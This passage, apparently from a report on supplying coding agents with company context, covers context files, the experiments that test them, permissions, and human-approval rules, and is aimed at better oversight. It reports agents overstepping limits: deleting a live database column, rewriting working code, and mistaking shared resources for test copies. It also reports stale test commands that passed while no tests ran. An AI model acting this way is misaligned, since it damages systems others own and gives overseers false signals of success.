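A knowledge graph stores things and the relations between them, for example that the monthly report reads the fee code column. The agent can ask for everything linked to the column and get an exact list. Meta (2026) built an index of this kind for a large data pipeline whose code is spread over several repositories. An agent used about 6,000 tokens to find what depends on a given item by exploring the files, and about 200 by looking it up in the index. Extracting the links from every system and keeping them current takes work. The agent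 also can't distinguish a missing link from the absence of a dependency. If the payments company built its graph from the shared code alone, the graph would show no readers for the column, and the agent would probably be more confident in its mistake.

An agent needs a live connection to see the current state of a company's systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A company runs a small program, called an MCP server, in front of a system such as a database. The server gives the harness a list of the operations it offers, and the harness shows this list to the model. When the model requests an operation, the server carries it out and returns the result. Lopopolo's team connected Codex to the running product's browser window, logs and performance measurements, so an engineer could ask it to get the start-up time below 800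 milliseconds and leave it to measure its own progress. However, the lists of operations take up room in the prompt, and a connection that can change data gives the agent new ways to do harm.

### What software projects use

Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools*, studied the documentation of five programming tools and identified eight ways to configure them through files in a project's repository. In February 2026, they searched 32,564 actively maintained open-source repositories on GitHub and found such files in 2,853.

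| Mechanism | What it is | Repositories | Share of the 2,853 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context files | Text loaded into every session | 2,586 | 90.6% |
| Settings | Options for how the tool behaves in the project | 290 | 10.2% |
| Rules | System-level instructions for the agent | 238 | 8.3% |
| Commands | Shortcuts with which a user sends a prepared prompt | 169 | 5.9% |
| Skills | Reusable knowledge and procedures | 158 | 5.5% |
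| Subagents | Specialised agents with their own context | 131 | 4.6% |
| MCP | Connections to outside tools and data | 75 | 2.6% |
| Hooks | Scripts that run at set points in the agent's work | 42 | 1.5% |

Context files were often the only mechanism in a repository. Of the 601 skills that Galster and colleagues found, 85.5 percent were plain text with no accompanying scripts, reference documents or templates.

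The same group repeated its search on a sample drawn in March 2026, described in *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026). Of 36,710 repositories, 4,738 had configuration files. Of those, 4,463 had context files, and most had nothing else. Skills appeared in 17.1 percent of the repositories set up for Claude Code, up from 9.6 percent in the first survey. The group changed its selection criteria between the surveys, so the two figures give only a rough idea of growth.

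Both surveys cover open-source projects, whose developers do much of their work in public. Private companies have more reason to connect agents to internal documents and live systems, and may set up these connections outside the repository, where the surveys would miss them. GitHub Copilot's MCP connections, for instance, are set up on a website. The surveys show that context files are the usual starting point, but they don't show how often companies use the other forms.

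For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories and labelled a sample of 332 by hand, using 16 kinds of content. Testing instructions appeared in 75.9 percent of the sample, details of how to write the code in 70.8 percent, and descriptions of the software's architecture in 68.1 percent. Only 14.8 percent covered security and 14.5 percent performance. Two people labelled each file in the sample and agreed on about 80 percent of the labels, and a third person settled the rest.

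A context file may omit security requirements because the project documents them elsewhere or enforces them with software, but the agent then has to find them itself. None of the 16 kinds of content specifically covers who may approve a change or who outside the project depends on it. The payments company's agent lacked both pieces of information, and a typical context file might not have supplied either.

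### Getting knowledge out of people

Organisations can start with the log of interventions, because every entry labelled as missing knowledge contains a fact that someone had to supply. Some tools collect such facts automatically. Claude Code writes notes based on the user's corrections and preferences and, according to Anthropic, loads them at the start of each conversation. OpenAI's data agent also stores corrections. The Decoder reports that one question, about daily users of ChatGPT's image generator, took the agent more than 22 minutes without this memory and 1 minute 22 seconds with it. OpenAI chose the example, and the times alone don't show whether the answers were equally good.

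Somebody should still check what the agent concludes from a correction. If an engineer tells it to leave the column alone, it might record a permanent ban when the engineer meant only until the end of the month.

Lopopolo's team also turned review comments and user-reported bugs into documentation or automated checks. When written guidance was not enough, the team made the rule part of the code. It wrote error messages for these checks that explain how to fix the problem, so the agent gets the instructions when it breaks the rule. The agent therefore does not need to know what to look up, at least for mistakes that software can detect.

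Incident reports show which unwritten facts have already caused damage. After the finance report breaks, the company could record that the report reads the fee code column. It should also record that searching the shared code never shows which columns the reporting tool reads, since this will protect other columns too.

Meta's account of its data pipeline gives the most detailed figures for a deliberate effort to collect such knowledge. More than 50 specialised agents worked through over 4,100 files. For each part of the code, they answered five questions:

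1. What does it configure?
2. How do people usually modify it?
3. Which patterns that are not obvious cause failures?
4. What does it depend on elsewhere?
5. What unwritten team knowledge can be found in the comments?

The result was 59 context files of 25 to 35 lines each and a record of more than 50 patterns that are not obvious from the code. One pattern resembles the payments example. Dozens of values are labelled "deprecated", which would normally mean they are due to be removed, but nobody may remove them because compatibility with existing data depends on them.

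In a preliminary test on only six tasks, agents with these files used about 40 percent fewer tool calls and tokens. Meta reports that guidance on complex procedures, which used to take about two days of research and conversations with engineers, now takes about 30 minutes. It does not compare how often the agents' changes were correct before and after it added the files. Meta says all 59 files together take up less than 0.1 percent of a modern model's context window. At roughly 1,000 tokens each, they would fill about 6 percent of a one-million-token window, so Meta's figure fits a single file better than the whole set.

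The agents got this knowledge by reading code and comments, although Meta describes it as having existed only in engineers' heads. Much of it must therefore have been recoverable from the files, even if nobody had stated it plainly. Collecting facts that left no trace there would require another method, such as interviews.

An interviewer could put Meta's questions to people, but ask about specific past decisions instead of "What do you know that isn't written down?" That question is hard to answer because people tend not to notice what they take for granted. The database owner can more easily go through the last five schema changes they refused or sent back and explain what worried them about each. The interviewer can then ask what a newcomer would have missed. An agent could draft the notes, but the owner should correct them before they go into a shared file.

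### What resists writing down

The database owner may be able to explain one refusal only by saying that the column's name looked like something finance would use. Polanyi described this sort of judgement, and turning it into a rule could easily produce a bad rule, such as a ban on deleting any column with "fee" in its name. It may be better to keep a record of each case, with the proposed change, the owner's decision and any reason the owner could give. However, a handful of cases may be too few for a model to learn from.

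Lopopolo describes capturing human taste once and then enforcing it everywhere. His examples are naming conventions, limits on file size and a preference for shared tools over duplicated ones, which are the parts of taste that software can check. He also says that the team is still learning where human judgement helps most and how to encode it. His project started from an empty repository, so the team could record its decisions as it made them. A company with a ten-year-old database has to work out why past decisions were made, and the people who made them may have left.

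Other knowledge could be written down, but people have good reason not to. Few employees would write in a shared file that the official approver always defers to a colleague, even if everyone knows it. Some facts are confidential, and others, such as who is covering for whom this week, change too quickly to be worth recording. In these cases the file can name the person or role to ask, and the agent has to wait for an answer.

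### Who may see what

An agent should have the same access to information as the person it works for. This is easy to get wrong when many people share one store of knowledge. Suppose the payments company builds its document search with an administrator's account that can read everything. Unless the search also checks each user's permissions, an engineer's agent could retrieve salary records while looking for something else.

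OpenAI's data agent stores each document with its permissions and checks them when it retrieves the document, according to ZenML's *Building an AI Data Agent for Enterprise-Scale Analytics*, a vendor's summary of OpenAI's account. If the company checked permissions only when it built the index, an employee who later moved from finance to engineering could keep access to finance documents through the agent.

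Memory can also leak confidential information. ZenML reports that the same agent stores corrections both globally and personally. If a finance employee mentions an unannounced price rise while correcting an agent, and the agent saves the correction globally, it could reveal the price rise to someone in sales. Context files carry the same risk when an agent with wide access writes them, because the restrictions on a document do not carry over to a summary of it. An agent that answers in a group chat should use only information that everyone in the group may see.

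Restrictions can also hide information the agent needs. If engineers cannot open the finance department's reports, a search by an engineer's agent will return nothing about the monthly report. The agent cannot tell whether nothing uses the column or whether it is not allowed to see what does. The company could let engineers see which columns each report uses but keep the reports' contents private. If even that would reveal too much, the search tool could show that it left out some results and name someone to ask.

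Mouzouni (2026), in *Context Kubernetes*, proposes a more elaborate design for controlling what reaches each agent. Its central rule is that an agent's permissions are always a strict subset of its user's:

P(agent) ⊂ P(user)

The agent can do only things that its user can do, and not all of them. This rule alone does not limit what the agent can read, since an agent could see everything its user sees and lack only, say, the right to sign contracts.

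The design divides company knowledge into domains, such as sales and finance, each with an owner and a file that sets its access rules. In Mouzouni's example, a sales representative's agent can read files about the clients assigned to that representative. The agent's requests for finance documents go through the finance domain, which applies the representative's permissions, and the agent has no access to human resources. Under this design, an engineer's agent at the payments company would get the fact about the column only if someone had classified it as open to engineers.

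Mouzouni compared a prototype with three simpler designs. The test used 200 queries on invented data for a 10-person consulting firm, with 12 context files.

| Design | Leaks | Irrelevant results |
|---|---|---|
| Search with no permissions | 375 | 80.9% |
| Search, then remove documents the user's role may not see | 0 | 82.8% |
| Send each query to the likely domain and apply the user's permissions | 295 | 64.0% |
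| Full Context Kubernetes design | 307 | 64.0% |

The simple filter leaked nothing, while the full design produced 307 leaks, almost as many as a search with no permissions. Using a language model to choose the domain reduced the full design's leaks to 161 and its irrelevant results to 35.1 percent. Mouzouni attributes the leaks to requests that cross domains, which make the results more complete. The 307 leaks are hard to reconcile with his claim of zero unauthorised deliveries, based on seven test cases, and his argument that sending a query to the wrong domain can never expose restricted documents.

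Mouzouni also used a formal method that checks every state a simplified model of the system can reach. The check confirmed that the model never serves expired content and that it refuses requests when the permission service is down. He had not yet run the corresponding check on the subset rule. He designed the data and the tests himself, and no organisation has used the system. The subset rule is sensible, but on this evidence a company would do better to start with the simple filter.

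### A context file for the payments database

The payments company could write the following file after its accident. The labels mark facts, rules that work only if the agent follows them, and rules that software must enforce.

```
# Changing the payments database

[fact] Programs outside this repository read the database.
       A code search will not find them.
[fact] The monthly finance report reads payments.fee_code.
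[fact] The database log covers 14 days, so it can miss monthly jobs.
[fact] docs/report-columns.md lists the columns each report reads.
       The finance department maintains it.
[fact] The database owner approves schema changes.
       docs/owners.md gives the current name.

[rule] Before you propose removing or renaming a column, check the
       list of report columns. If the column is not there, ask the
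       finance analyst.
[rule] In the approval request, name every reader you found and
       every system you could not search.

[enforced rule] Use only the test copy while preparing a change.
[enforced rule] Change the live schema only after the database owner
                has approved that exact command.
```

Most of the file consists of facts, because an agent can apply a fact to cases the writer did not foresee. The instruction "Do not delete fee_code" would protect only one column, and would still block its deletion after finance retired the report. The fact about the log helps with any column a monthly job might use. Facts go out of date, so the file points to lists that other people maintain instead of copying them.

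The rule about approval requests is meant to help the database owner. An owner who reads "the reporting tool was not searched" knows what to ask, but "delete unused column, all tests pass" gave no such guidance. Software could reject a request that leaves the list blank, but it could not easily tell whether the agent's list was complete.

The enforced rules need software because the harness passes the text of a context file to the model but doesn't make the model obey it. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied a project that told Claude Code to indent code by four spaces. Before the rule was added, 60.8 percent of the relevant lines that the agent added broke it, compared with 11.0 percent afterwards. In a second project, which used GitHub Copilot, violations fell from 20.2 to 7.6 percent. Other things may have changed in the two projects at the same time. Even if the rule caused the whole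 drop in the first project, the remaining 11.0 percent may be tolerable for indentation but not for a rule against deleting live data.

Anthropic's documentation likewise describes context files as context, not enforced configuration, and recommends a hook for blocking an action whatever the model decides. The payments company could limit the agent's database account to the test copy and have the harness hold any command for the live database until the owner approved it. Written rules are still useful because they save the agent from preparing work that the software would refuse.

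The company could keep these instructions as a skill or as a document in the repository. Either way, the main context file needs a line telling the agent to read them before it changes any schema. That line has to load in every session, because an agent that treats the column as unused would not look for the instructions.

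## Testing whether written context helps, and keeping it correct

The harness sends a context file to the model in every session, so even a useless line adds to the cost, and a wrong one can mislead the agent each time. The payments company therefore has reason to test its new file. Two experiments from early 2026 tested context files on software projects. Their results seem to conflict, since the files added cost in one and saved time in the other.

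### Two experiments on AGENTS.md files

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested four programming agents on two sets of tasks. The first, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects, none of which has a developer-written context file. The researchers built the second set from 138 tasks in 12 less-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. For this set, models wrote the task descriptions and the new tests used to check whether a solution works.

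Each agent tried each task once without a context file and once with a file that a model wrote using the command the agent's maker recommends. In the second set, each agent also tried each task with the developers' own file. The table gives success rates in percent, with averages calculated from the published figures.

| Agent and model | 300 tasks, no file | 300 tasks, model-written | 138 tasks, no file | 138 tasks, model-written | 138 tasks, developer-written |
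|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average success | 48.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |
| Average added cost | – | 20% | – | 23% | 19% |

Each success rate has a standard error of roughly 3 or 4 points, so average differences of about 2 points are weak evidence that context files help or hurt. In the February version, Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that context files tend to reduce success. In a later revision, they call the loss from model-written files and the gain from developer-written ones marginal, and neither is statistically significant.

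The added cost is statistically significant. Gloaguen and colleagues write that developer-written files raised the cost by at most 19 percent, but 19 percent is the average across the four agents in their figures. For GPT-5.2, the cost per task rose from $0.38 to $0.54, or 42 percent.

The cost rose largely because the agents followed the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. When the researchers removed the testing instructions from the model-written files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21 percent on the set of 138 tasks and by 16 percent on the set of 300, with no significant change in success.

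Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, tested only Codex, using the model GPT-5.2-Codex, on 124 pull requests from 10 projects. For each pull request, they restored the project to its state just before the developers merged it, and had a model write a task description based on the merged change. The agent then did the task with and without the project's AGENTS.md file.

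| Measure | Without the file | With the file | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median run time | 98.6 seconds | 70.3 seconds | −29% |
| Mean run time | 162.9 seconds | 129.9 seconds | −20% |
| Median output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | −17% |
| Mean output tokens | 5,745 | 4,591 | −20% |
| Median input tokens | 116,609 | 120,587 | +3% |
| Mean input tokens | 353,010 | 318,652 | −10% |

Only the differences in run time and output tokens are statistically significant. Lulla and colleagues inspected 50 results to check that the agent had made a real attempt, but they did not test whether its changes worked, so some of the faster runs may have produced worse code.

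### Why one found savings and the other added cost

The two groups measured different things. Gloaguen and colleagues counted steps and the total cost of using the model, including the cost of the text it reads. In the other study, the model wrote less in a typical run with the file but read slightly more. The difference in measures cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Gloaguen and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 used about 20 percent more reasoning tokens with developer-written files, while a closely related model in the other study wrote less.

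The tasks and context files differed too. Lulla and colleagues included only changes of up to 100 lines in no more than five files, and only context files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. In the 138 tasks, the average change was 119 lines and the largest was nearly 2,000, and the researchers used whatever context files the projects had.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, a study from July 2026 with newer models, Prakhar Khatri suggests that the earlier results may conflict because one study used Codex and the other Claude. But Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, and costs rose most with Codex and GPT-5.2.

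One of Khatri's results points to a better explanation. The context file for a project called opshin includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that file, Claude Code ran the suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and average time per attempt fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066. The result comes from only five tasks and could be chance, but the mechanism is plausible. Lines that steer the agent away from slow tests save time, while instructions to run extra checks add cost, so the average effect depends on which lines the files contain.

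Context files did not improve correctness more for the newer models. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53.3 percent of attempts without a context file and 55.6 percent with one. For Codex with GPT-5.5, the figures were 58.8 and 56.9 percent. Khatri looked at attempts that failed only a few tests and found programming mistakes. In one, the agent retried after a login token failed, but the task required it to renew the token in advance. He found no failure that a missing fact about the project would explain.

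Instruction files may work better when they are written more carefully. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Shepard and Albrecht, who refined instruction files by testing them on artificial bugs. The refined files helped agents find the relevant code and complete more tasks.

These experiments all used programming tasks. The two that compared success with and without ordinary context files, published in early 2026 by Gloaguen and colleagues and by Khatri, judged success only by running tests on the project's code. Neither measured knowledge of unwritten company rules, work that spans several systems, or harm that a file prevented. At the payments company, the agent would pass the tests whether or not it knew about the finance report. With the context file, it would check the list of report columns, ask the analyst and wait, but these measures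 would record only the extra steps.

Khatri leaves open whether a file would help if it held a fact the agent could not infer. In the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, success fell steeply when necessary facts were missing, which suggests that such a file would help, at least on tasks that depend on the fact.

### Testing a file on the company's own work

An organisation can run the same comparison on its own tasks, in the kind of safe copy it used to test the causes of failures:

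1. Take finished tasks from the intervention log, but leave out those that people used when writing the file, because it may contain their answers.
2. Write down what counts as success before the first run. At the payments company, this should include whether the finance report still works.
3. Run each task several times with the file and several times without it, in mixed order, with the same model, harness and permissions. Clear the agent's saved memory between runs, so that it cannot carry a fact from one to the next.
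4. Record the result, cost, run time and minutes of human help for every run.
5. Average the runs for each task, then compare the two averages task by task.

Some work, such as a contract summary or a reply to a customer, can't be tested automatically. Someone who knows the job should judge it without knowing which runs had the file.

If the file helps, the company can find out which lines matter by removing one at a time and rerunning the tasks that line could affect. If removing a line changes nothing, it is probably not worth keeping. But two lines may duplicate each other, so that removing either one has no effect and removing both does. The company should therefore test again after each deletion.

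Testing a line of written context that guards against a rare accident requires a task designed so that the accident could happen. An ordinary sample of tasks might contain no schema changes, which would make the facts about the finance report look useless.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time without the file and 70 percent with it. For a comparison of two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual estimate of the number of runs needed in each condition is

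n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent if the file makes no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. Here the result is

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353

The company would need about 353 runs with the file and 353 without. The next table shows how much smaller tests would miss.

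| Runs in each condition | Expected successes without and with the file | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 and 14 | 15 points | About 10% |
| 100 | 60 and 70 | 6.7 points | About 32% |
| 353 | 212 and 247 | 3.6 points | About 80% |

With 20 runs in each condition, there is roughly a 30% chance that the file will appear to make no difference or to do harm.

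The formula treats the runs as independent, but repeated runs of one task tend to give similar results. Running a single task 353 times would show only whether the file helps with that task. About 118 tasks with three runs each would be much better, and Khatri estimates from simulations that detecting a 10-point difference takes 120 to 200 tasks. In his simulation of 17 tasks with a true difference of 15 points, going from three runs per task to ten raised the chance of detecting it from 13 to 58 percent, although he says that extra repeats barely help. Repeats are therefore useful when tasks are scarce, but they cannot show whether the file helps with other kinds of work.

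Few companies will run 700 tests for one file, but larger effects need far fewer runs. If a fact raises success from 20 to 80 percent on the tasks that need it, the formula gives about seven runs in each condition. Ten or more would be safer because the formula is rough for small samples. The payments company would therefore learn more from testing its facts about report columns on a few schema changes than from testing the whole file on a broad mix of work.

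### Instructions that have gone out of date

The result of testing an instruction file holds only while the file is correct. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, checked the instruction files of 356 repositories with a program that compares documentation against code. In 23.0 percent of them, the program found references to code that no longer seemed to exist.

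Outdated instructions do not always make the agent fail. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three real instruction lines that became wrong when developers moved files: a command for running tests, the location of some code, and a procedure for adding a component. They gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 a total of 22 bugs to fix, with each line left as it was, corrected or removed. Over 732 runs, the agents fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions.

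The difference was in how the agents worked. With the outdated command, they used the old test folder in 78 of 80 runs. That folder no longer existed, so the command ran no tests, but the harness recorded a success because of how the agents shortened the output. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, its first check of its fix tested nothing. Sonnet needed 7.8 tool calls in a typical run, compared with 5.8 when the command was correct, although this difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Removing the line did not reduce the number of calls, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests.

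By contrast, no agent followed the outdated code location, because no task needed that file. Mehtiyev and colleagues expect the most waste from lines that nearly every task uses, so a company with little time should check those first.

An outdated instruction about how to write code can damage the result. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and all the existing code used another. They asked Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol to add a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1 percent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

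Xu and Wu attribute this to how the agent receives the two sources. The harness presents the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower so that text hidden in a web page cannot take control of the agent. When they added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code and report any conflict, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent.

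In all 40 projects, however, the file was the outdated source. A company sometimes writes a new rule because its existing code is wrong, for example when it decides to stop storing fees as rounded decimals. The added sentence could then make the agent copy the old mistake. It is safer to apply the sentence only to lines that describe the code, and to mark deliberate changes as new rules.

A correct file can also go out of date during a session. In one example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent reads that a shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent relies on what it read earlier and says that an order of 60 does not qualify. The payments agent might check the list of report columns on Monday and receive approval on Thursday, after finance has added a report. It should check the list again just before it deletes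 anything.

### Contradictions, excess length and copied material

If two instructions conflict, the agent may follow different ones in different runs. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), a study of common mistakes in these files, quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that Claude may choose between contradictory rules arbitrarily. Inconsistent results on the same task are a reason to look for contradictions within or between the company's, team's and user's files. A language model can compare the files before a run and list the conflicts, but a person with authority over both rules has to decide which one applies.

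Files also tend to grow, because people add instructions more often than they delete them. The effect of length itself is unclear. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relation between a file's length and either success or cost, in files of up to about 2,000 words. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI had trouble with one large file, but some of its rules were also out of date. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports that McMillan found agents follow instructions less closely as a session goes on. So if an agent obeys a rule early in a session but breaks it later, shortening the file may not help, and the harness may need to repeat or enforce the rule.

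Software enforcement helps with rules that a program can check. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that a system called ContextCov turned the rules in AGENTS.md files into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3 percent, compared with 67.0 percent when the same rules were only in the prompt.

Copied material is harder to notice because it is usually true. Many context files describe a project's folders, which an agent can list itself. Gloaguen and colleagues found that these overviews did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner. When they deleted all other documentation from the projects used for the 138 tasks, model-written context files raised success by 2.7 percent on average. The files contained useful information, but agents could normally find it elsewhere in the project.

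### Owners, review dates and automatic tests

Someone has to notice these faults, and agents seldom point them out. In the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents used an outdated path in 133 of the runs where the old line was still in place. They mentioned the problem in 21 of their final reports, but never proposed correcting the instruction or edited the file. Their task was only to fix a bug, so they weren't obliged to correct the file, but the next agent would run into the same problem.

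*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving each instruction an owner, a reason, an outcome it is meant to affect, an event that triggers a review and a condition for deleting it. Keeping such a record for every line would be excessive in a small file, but it is worthwhile for facts that could cause damage. The payments company could keep the following record outside the context file, so that it takes up no room in the prompt.

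| Line in the file | Owner | Review when | Automatic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database log covers 14 days | Database owner | Someone changes the log settings | Compare the line with the actual setting each night |
| The monthly finance report reads `payments.fee_code` | Finance analyst | Finance changes or retires the report | Search the report's definition for the column |
| `docs/owners.md` gives the database owner's name | Head of engineering | Someone changes jobs | Check that the person still has an active account |
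| Ask the finance analyst about columns missing from the list | Finance analyst | Every three months | None |

The nightly comparison shows whether the line about the log is true. An active account shows only that the database owner still works at the company, and they may have moved to another team. No program can check whether the finance analyst is still the right person to ask, so the last line has a review date. The second line can be deleted once finance retires the report.

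For longer documents, software can at least detect that something has changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes storing a document with a hash, a short code calculated from its source material. If the source changes, a new hash won't match the stored one, and the owner knows to check the document, though it may still be correct. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a script that runs at the start of each session and warns the agent if developers have changed part of the code without updating its description. Outdated documents had misled the project's agents at least twice. In one case, an agent's code calculated the damage in a game from values the developers had already replaced. The code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing.

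Commands in a context file are easier to check, because software can run them every night. For a test command, the check should require that at least one test ran, since the outdated command in the experiment appeared to succeed without running any.

The company can also ask its agents to report conflicts between the file and the code. With the sentence that Xu and Wu added, both agents did so in all 160 runs. These reports should go to the line's owner, because the engineer who asked for the feature may not know whether the file or the code is right.

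## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

A correct context file informs the agent but doesn't authorise it to act. In the payments company's file, an enforced rule makes the agent wait for the database owner's approval before it changes the live schema. The company also needs to decide whether the agent's other actions, such as emailing a customer or merging code, require approval. Approving every file the agent reads would take up most of people's time, but without any approvals, they would discover that a schema change affected the finance report only after the report broke.

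### Five criteria

An organisation can ask five questions about an action:

1. Can someone undo it?
2. What is its blast radius, meaning how many systems, people or records could it harm if it is wrong?
3. Does anything leave the organisation?
4. Does someone else own the thing it affects?
5. Does a law or contract require a particular person to decide?

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) illustrates reversibility in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) by comparing an agent that schedules meetings with one that emails people outside the organisation. The first can reschedule after a mistake, but the second can't take an email back. IMDA adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates obligations, as a sale or a contract does. How quickly a mistake can be reversed also matters. The payments company could restore a deleted column from a backup,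 but perhaps not before finance had sent out a wrong report.

Agents can misjudge how much damage an action could do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes honest mistakes in which an agent takes a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) for its own. Whoever writes the approval rules should therefore judge the potential damage by what the agent's access would let it do, not by what the agent expects to happen.

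Ownership matters even when an action is small, internal and easy to undo, because the owner of whatever the agent would change has the right to decide and often knows what else depends on it. Information can also leave the organisation without anyone choosing to send it, because whatever the agent reads goes into the model's prompt, and another company may run the model.

IMDA's examples of decisions that need a particular person are final decisions in fields such as healthcare and law, and actions that could create legal liability. In one of its case studies, agents from the recruitment software company X0PA rank candidates but leave shortlisting and final selection to recruiters and hiring managers. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A company still has to check its own contracts and the laws of its sector to find out who may sign what, because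 a general list can't cover this.

### Singapore's guidance on approval points

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions and for irreversible ones, such as deleting data permanently or making a payment. It also recommends approval in two cases that the five questions don't cover. The first is unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The second is an action that exceeds a limit set by the user, such as a price above which the agent must ask before buying. IMDA says continuous human oversight of all agent work is impractical at scale, but the organisation and the people overseeing the agents remain accountable.

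One of the framework's case studies comes from Dayos, a company that builds business agents and uses one for its own IT support. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, requests for access | Acts once the employee who asked confirms. A reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
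| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Finds the cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

Sorting by type of request is a practical way to start, because Dayos had to decide only once for each type. But the company describes every action in the largest group as reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. If the agent gives someone access to the wrong files, Dayos can withdraw the access later, but the person may already have read them. The employee who confirms the action is also the one who requested the access.

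### Deny, allow or ask

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe the usual way to implement such decisions in software. The harness first checks each action against deny rules, which block it even if a person would approve it. It then checks allow rules, which let low-risk actions through, and sends everything else to a person. An action that nobody anticipated therefore needs a person's approval instead of running automatically.

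Companies can also write ask rules, which products apply in different orders. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and the first match decides. Docker's agent software uses the order deny, allow, ask, and Docker warns that an ask rule doesn't override a matching allow rule. If the payments company allowed all database commands and added an ask rule for schema changes, the deletion would wait for approval under Claude Code's order but go ahead under Docker's. Keeping allow rules narrow is therefore safer, as is testing them by having the agent attempt something it should not be able to do.

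A vendor can also change its default rules. In Anthropic's automatic mode, a classifier decides on most risky actions instead of the user. When Anthropic introduced the mode, the default rules blocked the agent from sending changes straight to the main shared version of the code. Anthropic's current documentation lists this action as allowed by default, so a company that wants a person to check such changes has to write the rule itself.

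Deny rules suit actions that no agent should take, even if its user agrees. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, Claude Code users can't lift a deny rule that their organisation manages centrally. An employee can still do the work by hand, as employees at Dayos do with security changes.

The next table applies the criteria to ten actions at the payments company.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Blast radius | Leaves the company? | Someone else owns it? | Rule |
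|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project folder | Nothing changes | None | No | No | Allow |
| Edit code on the agent's own branch | Yes | One branch | No | No | Allow |
| Run tests on the test copy | Yes | The test copy | No | No | Allow |
| Message the engineer who set the task | A correction is easy | One person | No | No | Allow |
| Read customers' payment records | No, once someone has seen them | Every customer in the results | Yes, if another company runs the model | Yes | Ask the data owner |
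| Merge code into the live product | Usually | Everyone who uses the product | No | Yes | Ask a reviewer |
| Delete a shared branch | Only if someone has a copy | Everyone working on it | No | Yes | Ask the branch's owner |
| Email a customer | No | One customer or many | Yes | No | Ask the account manager |
| Turn off the payment audit log | No, the missing entries never existed | The whole company | No | Yes | Deny |
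| Pay a supplier | Only if the supplier returns the money | The company's funds | Yes | Yes | Ask the person named in the bank agreement |

A company that sends thousands of identical receipts a day might instead let its agent send emails that follow a fixed template without approval, and require approval for all other emails.

Deleting the column is one step in a longer task, and most of the steps need no approval.

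| Step | Rule | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Search the shared code for programs that read the column | Allow | – |
| Check the list of report columns and message the finance analyst | Allow | – |
| Delete the column in the test copy and run the report there | Allow | – |
| Change the live finance report so that it no longer reads the column | Ask | Finance analyst |
| Delete the column from the live database | Ask | Database owner |
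| Use the engineer's password if the agent's own access is too limited | Deny | – |
| Check the totals in the next report | Allow | – |

### Approving a step, a plan, a product or a budget

The company also has to choose what people approve. They can approve each tool call, a plan before the work starts, a finished product such as a pull request, or a budget within which the agent is free to act.

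| What the person approves | What they see | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Each tool call | One command at a time | Harm from several steps that each look harmless |
| A plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Anything the plan leaves out or the agent decides later |
| A finished product | The result | Side effects of making it, such as messages sent or data copied |
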